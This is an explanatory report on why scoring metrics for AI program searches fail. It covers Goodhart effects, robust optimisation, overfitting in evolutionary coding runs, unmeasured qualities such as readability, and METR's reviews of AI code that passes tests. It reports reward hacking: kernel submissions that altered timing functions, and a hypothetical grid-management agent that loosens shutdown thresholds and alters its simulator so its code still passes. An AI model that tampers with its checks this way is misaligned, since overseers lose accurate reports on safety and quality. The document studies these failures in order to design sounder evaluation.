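Program searches can produce enormous errors. Vesper's circle-packing searches produced a false score of more than 10 billion, and averaging it with three accurate scores would still give more than 2.5 billion.

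### Errors that depend on quality

An exploit is a bad candidate with a large scoring error in its favour, so the error depends on the candidate's quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore drop the assumption that error and goal are independent. They call the Goodhart effect benign if the metric loses its correlation with the goal among top scorers but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum.

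For bell curves, let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance. If a is larger than b, the real share of a gain at very high scores is

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

and the effect is always benign. Taking a = 1 and b = 0.25, which matches the average of four independent metrics, the share is 0.80 when c is zero. It falls to 0.71 when c is 0.25 and rises to 1.00 when c is −0.25.

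A negative covariance, where worse candidates get more generous errors, can be disastrous when the error has heavy tails, even though it looks helpful. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the error follows a power law and large errors occur mostly in poor candidates. As the score rises, the goal falls to its minimum, which is the strong effect. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a given large error then implies an even worse candidate. A designer who measured only the covariance would see the same sign in both cases.

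Majka and El-Mhamdi propose combining several metrics to weaken Goodhart's law, but they leave the question of how to combine them to future work. The calculations above for averages and lowest scores apply standard probability to their setting. The calculations don't cover errors that depend on quality in the same way across all the metrics, which is the case that matters most for exploits.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. But for any positive amount of information, some proxy with that much information improves on existing performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. More metrics can supply more information, so they might raise the safe level of search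 pressure, but the theorem doesn't specify that level.

### Optimising for the worst plausible goal

Another approach is to accept that the proxy is imperfect and train for the worst case. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start with an existing "reference" policy, a rule that an agent uses to choose its actions. They assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy in the situations this policy encounters, and they train a new policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable reward consistent with that correlation. "Correlated" in the title refers to one proxy and the true reward, not to several metrics.

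The problem reduces to a single formula. With the proxy scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the new policy maximises

r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²),

where p is its average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy's. If r is 1, the penalty disappears and the policy simply maximises the proxy. If r is 0.3, the penalty has about three times the weight of the proxy.

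The researchers tested this max-min method in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy rewarded speed, while the true reward counted commuting time. The pandemic proxy left out political costs, and the tomato-watering agent earned a false bonus for standing at a sprinkler. The other two tasks were controlling blood glucose and training a language model, where a 70-million-parameter reward model served as the proxy for an 8-billion-parameter one. The table compares max-min with ORPO, an earlier method that also penalises departures from the reference policy. A true reward of 0 means performance equal to the reference policy's.

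| Environment | True reward: ORPO → max-min | Worst-case reward: ORPO → max-min |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 → 12.7 | −19,600 → −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 → 1.3 | −5,310,000 → −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 → 6,300 | −27.5 → −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.3 → 4.6 | −1.5 → −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 → 5.4 | −1.8 → −0.1 |

Max-min had a better worst case than ORPO in all five environments, which is what it trains for, but it earned less true reward in three of them. Its protection against the worst case helped in the pandemic simulation, where ORPO ended up worse than the reference policy. The comparison of true rewards also favours ORPO because the researchers chose its settings by looking at the true reward, which a designer usually can't do.

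In the language model task, the policy trained with an ensemble of reward models had the highest proxy score of the three trained policies and the lowest true score. The true score rose from 15.97 before training to 16.12 with the ensemble, 16.32 with max-min and 16.51 with ORPO. This is one experiment with a small proxy, but here limiting how far training could move the model raised the true score more than combining scores did.

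A second version of the method is closer to a scorer with several metrics. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and trains against the worst plausible weights. In the traffic task, it scored 0.20 under those weights, compared with −0.06 for ordinary max-min and −0.69 for ORPO. When the test used the true reward's features, including one that the proxy lacked, its score fell to −0.12, while ordinary max-min stayed at −0.06. In the pandemic task, its score also fell, from 0.65 to −0.17, but was still better than the other methods' scores. Protection against wrong weights is therefore less useful when a relevant metric is missing.

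Both versions need an estimate of r. Liu and colleagues found no principled way to choose it and recommend starting with a moderate value. The penalty also discourages behaviour unlike the reference policy's. This is sensible for controlling an insulin pump, but it makes searching for new algorithms harder, because the search is supposed to find programs unlike the one it started with.

### Gains and overfitting in 121 searches

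*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines real program searches in the most detail. Its dataset, EvoTrace, records 121 runs of 100 iterations each, across four search frameworks, five language models and 16 tasks. Six of the tasks are mathematical constructions and ten are programming contest problems. EvoTrace includes the full code of every candidate and its parent, so researchers can rerun any step.

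Many of the gains on the mathematical tasks were real but of a modest kind. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only their numerical constants, using a standard optimiser with 24 trials per program. This improved 22 of them. Of the 15 that they compared with the final result of the same run, 13 matched or beat it. In the best case, a run had scored 0.521 after 100 iterations, and tuning one of its earlier programs raised the score to 0.886. Late in a run, the search was often doing work that a standard optimiser could do better with less compute.

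Searches also explored less than the number of candidates suggested. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. The winning program was usually only four edits from the starting program on the contest problems and six on the mathematical ones. Even so, four edits would be enough for an exploit that beats three checks one at a time.

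For the contest problems, the search used only a public score, and Pelleriti and colleagues later rescored the programs on the contest's private tests. The table covers the runs in which the public score improved or stayed level, and counts them by how the private score changed.

| Framework | Runs scored | Private score rose | Private score fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
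| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The private score fell in 9 of the 30 runs and rose in 9. Pelleriti and colleagues write that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but by these counts three did. Most of the losses were small, some only a few rating points, but three were severe. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, although both had improved their public scores. Overfitting was more closely tied to the problem than to the framework, which suggests that the scorer mattered more than the search method.

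These losses are ordinary overfitting to a set of test cases, and they occurred after only about 100 candidates. Because every run had the same budget, the totals don't show whether a longer search would overfit more. Researchers could partly answer this by using the saved programs to rescore each new best program and see whether the private score tends to peak before the public one.

Tampering with the scorer is less common in searches of this size. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes searches that tried 90 to 180 candidates each, and an audit found no access to the evaluator or the hidden test cases. In NVIDIA's kernel study, about 3% of submissions altered the timing functions. At that rate, 90 candidates would include around three cases, so the small number of candidates is unlikely to fully explain the lack of tampering. The choice of model, task and harness probably matters too.

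## What a set of metrics leaves unmeasured

Suppose all four metrics for the sorting task are accurate and independent, and no candidate can tamper with them. A search could still replace program A's plain code with several hundred lines of special cases that run 2% faster. Nobody can maintain the new program, but it is just as correct and uses no more memory, so a weighted sum, a gate and Pareto selection would all prefer it. The speedup is real, unlike one gained by storing the test answers. But the scorer has no metric for readability, so the program loses no points for being unreadable, whatever the weights are.

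### A worker with two tasks

Economists studied the same problem in setting pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one example, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which they don't. The teacher's pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus rate multiplied by the test score. Even without a bonus, the teacher teaches some of both, because the model assumes that people willingly work up to a point.

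The tasks compete if an hour spent on one makes an hour on the other more tiring. Suppose the teacher spends 20 hours a week on each without a bonus, and each step up in the bonus rate adds four hours of basic skills and removes two hours of thinking skills. The last two columns give the teaching's value to the school, counting an hour of basic skills as 1.

| Bonus rate | Basic skills (hours) | Thinking skills (hours) | Value if both are worth the same | Value if thinking is worth three times as much |
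|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 1 | 24 | 18 | 42 | 78 |
| 2 | 28 | 16 | 44 | 76 |
| 5 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 70 |

Test scores rise with every step, but in the last column the school is better off paying no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate amounts to

α = (B₁ − d × B₂) / (1 + N),

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. N increases with the error in the measurement and the worker's dislike of risk. Here d is one half, so the best bonus is zero when an hour of thinking skills is worth twice an hour of basic skills. Above that, the formula gives a negative bonus. A perfectly accurate test doesn't change this, because accuracy affects only N. If the tasks help each other, d is negative and the best bonus is larger.

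Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a building contractor whose work is worthless to the homeowner if the contractor ignores unmeasured qualities, such as courtesy and detail. In their model, any reward for finishing on time makes the contractor ignore them, so a fixed wage is best, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

In a program search, the nearest equivalent to a smaller bonus is weaker selection, with fewer rounds or a cap on the credit for speed. This helps only if the language model writes reasonably readable code without any reward for it, as the teacher teaches thinking skills without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Similarly, a search could optimise one small function while people write the code around it.

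### Rewards that omit some attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a more general result about an AI system that optimises only part of what a person wants. They assume that:

- the person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each
- the attributes share limited resources, so at the limit one can rise only if another falls
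- each attribute has a lowest possible level
- the reward covers only some of the attributes and increases with each of them
- the system keeps optimising until the reward is as high as it can go.

If the system settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the metrics is at its lowest level. If one were higher, the system could increase its reward by lowering that attribute and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

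Their example is a service that recommends content and has four attributes of equal value: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100, a cap that reflects the limits of users' attention and screen space. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, revenue and engagement start at 2, and diversity and well-being start at about 6.8, for a total value of 17.6. As the system raises revenue and engagement together, the total rises to a maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the other two reach zero. The same calculation gives the final total for other rewards.

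| Attributes in the reward | Final total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 |

Each added attribute improves the result. But a reward that covers three of the four still ends slightly below the starting total of 17.6.

The losses can be much larger if an omitted attribute can fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, the true value can fall below any level the person names if the floor on one omitted attribute is low enough. One sufficient set of conditions includes diminishing returns, meaning that each further gain in an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it uses. There is a limit to how unreadable code can become, but a security hole could do far more harm than any speedup could offset.

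The theorem describes the end of a complete optimisation, but most program searches stop much earlier. When the starting program is crude, many edits make it faster without making anything else worse. The conflict appears once those edits run out. The winning programs that Pelleriti and colleagues examined were usually only a few edits from the starting program.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes at their current levels, so that any gain in the reward is a real gain. This is hard because it requires protecting qualities that nobody has listed. The other is to update the reward regularly, so that it always covers the attributes in which an extra unit of resources would do the most good. In the recommendation example, the reward should cover revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, when the person should stop the system.

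Updating is guaranteed to help only if the system changes the world slowly relative to the updates and doesn't waste resources. If the system might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the safest choice in the model is to switch it off immediately. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. The model also assumes that the person can observe the omitted attributes, which in a program search would require someone to read the programs.

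### The information in a few metrics

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a lower limit on how much a proxy must specify before a fully capable agent can safely maximise it:

information ≥ (1/p) × D.

D reflects the number of bits needed to identify one acceptable outcome. The other factor, p, is the agent's chance of achieving an outcome if it tries, averaged over the environments it might face, for the outcome where that average is highest. If p is small, most acceptable outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to identify about 1/p acceptable outcomes.

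Suppose the designer needs an average true reward of at least 0.5, and an agent that pursues an arbitrary goal would earn about 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits. A scorer whose code and test data fit in 5 kilobytes contains at most 40,000 bits. A fifth metric that takes another kilobyte adds at most 8,000 bits, about 0.2% of the shortfall.

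These numbers are only illustrative, but the paper's own estimate for a coding agent is far larger. The paper treats an outcome as the full record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. It suggests that a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Many metrics don't fit this assumption, since one short rule can compare the speed of every program. A second version of the theorem lets similar outcomes share a value, but still treats the values of different groups as unrelated. The bound is therefore more worrying for an agent that can affect the world in many ways than for a search that writes sorting programs in an isolated environment.

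The paper's Goldilocks' law covers less capable agents, whose capability is limited by a penalty for behaving differently from an uninformed baseline. The law doesn't specify how large the penalty must be, so a designer can't use it to work out how many more rounds a fifth metric would allow.

In one hypothetical example from the paper, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on two metrics: the number of outages and performance on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Both metrics look good, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has increased. A designer could forbid both changes after discovering them, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

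### When an omission is harmless

Metrics can omit some things without misleading a search. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if it never scores one behaviour above another that has a higher true reward. The proxy may still score two behaviours equally when one is better.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because giving up one of those rooms to clean the kitchen never makes the house cleaner overall. If it counts only the attic, it is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. Roughly, omissions are safe if together they matter no more than any single thing the reward includes.

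Almost no scorer that measures speed precisely can meet this standard. If the scorer registers a speedup of 0.1%, all the omitted qualities together would have to be worth no more than that speedup. Rounding speed to the nearest 10% would help, because a tiny speedup would then raise the score only if it crossed a rounding boundary.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all randomised behaviours, an unhackable proxy must either rank the behaviours exactly as the true reward does or score them all equally. Useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of behaviours, unless all the behaviours are equivalent. Programs below a fixed length form a finite set, so a safe scorer for them could exist, but the proof doesn't help a designer recognise one.

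They also call their definition arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the system already in use. Such a proxy is hackable only if maximising it gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does.

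If the recommendation service had started with a total of 15 instead of 17.6, a reward covering three attributes would have passed this test, because the total ends at 17.3, but it would still have reduced the fourth attribute to zero. Many designers would accept that if the omitted attribute were readability, but not if it were security.

### English hospitals under targets

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) summarises a study by Bevan and Hood of the targets that governed English health care in the 2000s. Bevan and Hood took three kinds of gaming from research on Soviet factories: managers avoided beating a target by much in case the next one was higher, performance clustered around the target, and organisations met targets by neglecting important things that nobody measured.

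Waiting times in emergency departments were one target. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency department. This closely matches the economic models, because the hospitals took shared staff from the service that didn't count towards the target. Other responses changed the measurement more than the care. Hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had been.

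The 21-point gap could partly reflect errors in patients' memories or differences in who answered the survey. It also doesn't show that the targets made care worse overall, since waits may have been longer before the targets. But the cancelled operations show that people under pressure to meet a target sacrifice other work. The result would have looked like an improvement if only emergency waits had been measured.

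### Code that passes its tests

The best data on unmeasured qualities in software comes from *Research Update* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the project developers' own tests 38% of the time. The researchers reviewed 15 of its submissions and found that none was ready to use.

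Four of the 15 submissions passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other code quality problems. One didn't implement the core function correctly, a fault the tests should have caught. The researchers estimated that the four would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original developers needed for the tasks.

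A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real software problems and tests grade their fixes. Four developers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The developers did not know whether an AI or a person had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%.

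Even after this adjustment, the developers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when the developers judged the work than when the tests did. Some rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's standards. Others were for breaking other code or not solving the problem, so part of the gap comes from tests that measured correctness badly.

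The developers ignored missing tests, which favored the models in the comparison. But the models were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't revise their work after feedback, as people usually do. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

Neither study shows a search sacrificing quality to get a higher score. The agent in the 2025 study couldn't see the tests, and nobody selected its programs by their test results. Except for faults in core functionality, its faults were about as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed. The tests left a lot unmeasured, but the agent would probably have neglected documentation whatever the tests contained.

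The 2026 study has some evidence against a simple trade-off. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the benchmark's tests don't measure. Test scores rose faster than the developers' approval, by about 10 points a year across the five models. But among only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference was 4 points, with a standard error of 12, which is too uncertain to show that the gap is widening.

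### What additional metrics can still do

An incomplete set of metrics can still be much better than a smaller one. In the recommendation example, going from one attribute to three raised the final total from 10 to 17.3. Designers can also turn several items on METR's list into checks that are easy to run, such as whether the code follows the project's formatting rules. Thomas and Uminsky recommend that organisations use many metrics, avoid reducing them to a single score, and combine them with people's accounts of their experience.

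But an added metric can draw more effort away from the qualities that remain unmeasured. If the school adds a bonus for a second tested subject, and this takes another two hours a week from thinking skills, the loss doubles to four hours. Whether the new metric helps depends on whether what it covers is more valuable than what it displaces.

The other reply is that a gap in the metrics does harm only if exploiting it raises a candidate's score. This is mostly right. If clear variable names don't slow a program down, selecting for speed won't favour programs without them. But an edit that makes the names confusing doesn't lower the score, so such edits could accumulate over many rounds. This drift should usually do less damage than sacrificing unmeasured qualities for a higher score, because drift doesn't favour the worst candidates.

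### Testing for omitted qualities

A designer can estimate what happens to unmeasured qualities by leaving a measurable one out of the score. For the sorting task, the designer would run the search without the memory metric, then measure how much memory the winning programs use. If memory use gets much worse, other qualities that compete with speed are probably at risk too. Repeating this for each metric would show which qualities worsen most when they are left out. The result is only a guide, because readability may not compete with speed the way memory use does.

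Qualities with no automatic metric need human reviewers. METR's 2025 review has a useful starting list: core function, test coverage, documentation, formatting and other code quality. Reviewers should also say in their own words what would stop them from using the program, since a fixed list will miss any quality nobody thought to include. Reviewers should not know the programs' scores, and the programs they review should include some good human-written ones. Without the 68% approval rate for human work as a baseline, METR would have attributed some disagreements among developers to the models.

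The reviewers should compare the starting program with winners from early, middle and late rounds. If readability falls as the score rises, selecting for score may be the cause, or the loss may be drift from repeated edits. To find out which, the designer can have the same language model make the same number of edits, with parents chosen at random from the programs that pass the correctness check. If readability falls equally in both sets, selection isn't causing the loss. If it falls only in the programs selected by score, the scorer needs a metric or limit for readability, or the search should stop earlier.

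A small review can find common faults but not rare ones. If a tenth of winning programs have a serious fault that no metric detects, reviewers need to examine 29 winners from separate searches to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If only one winner in 100 has the fault, they need to examine about 300.
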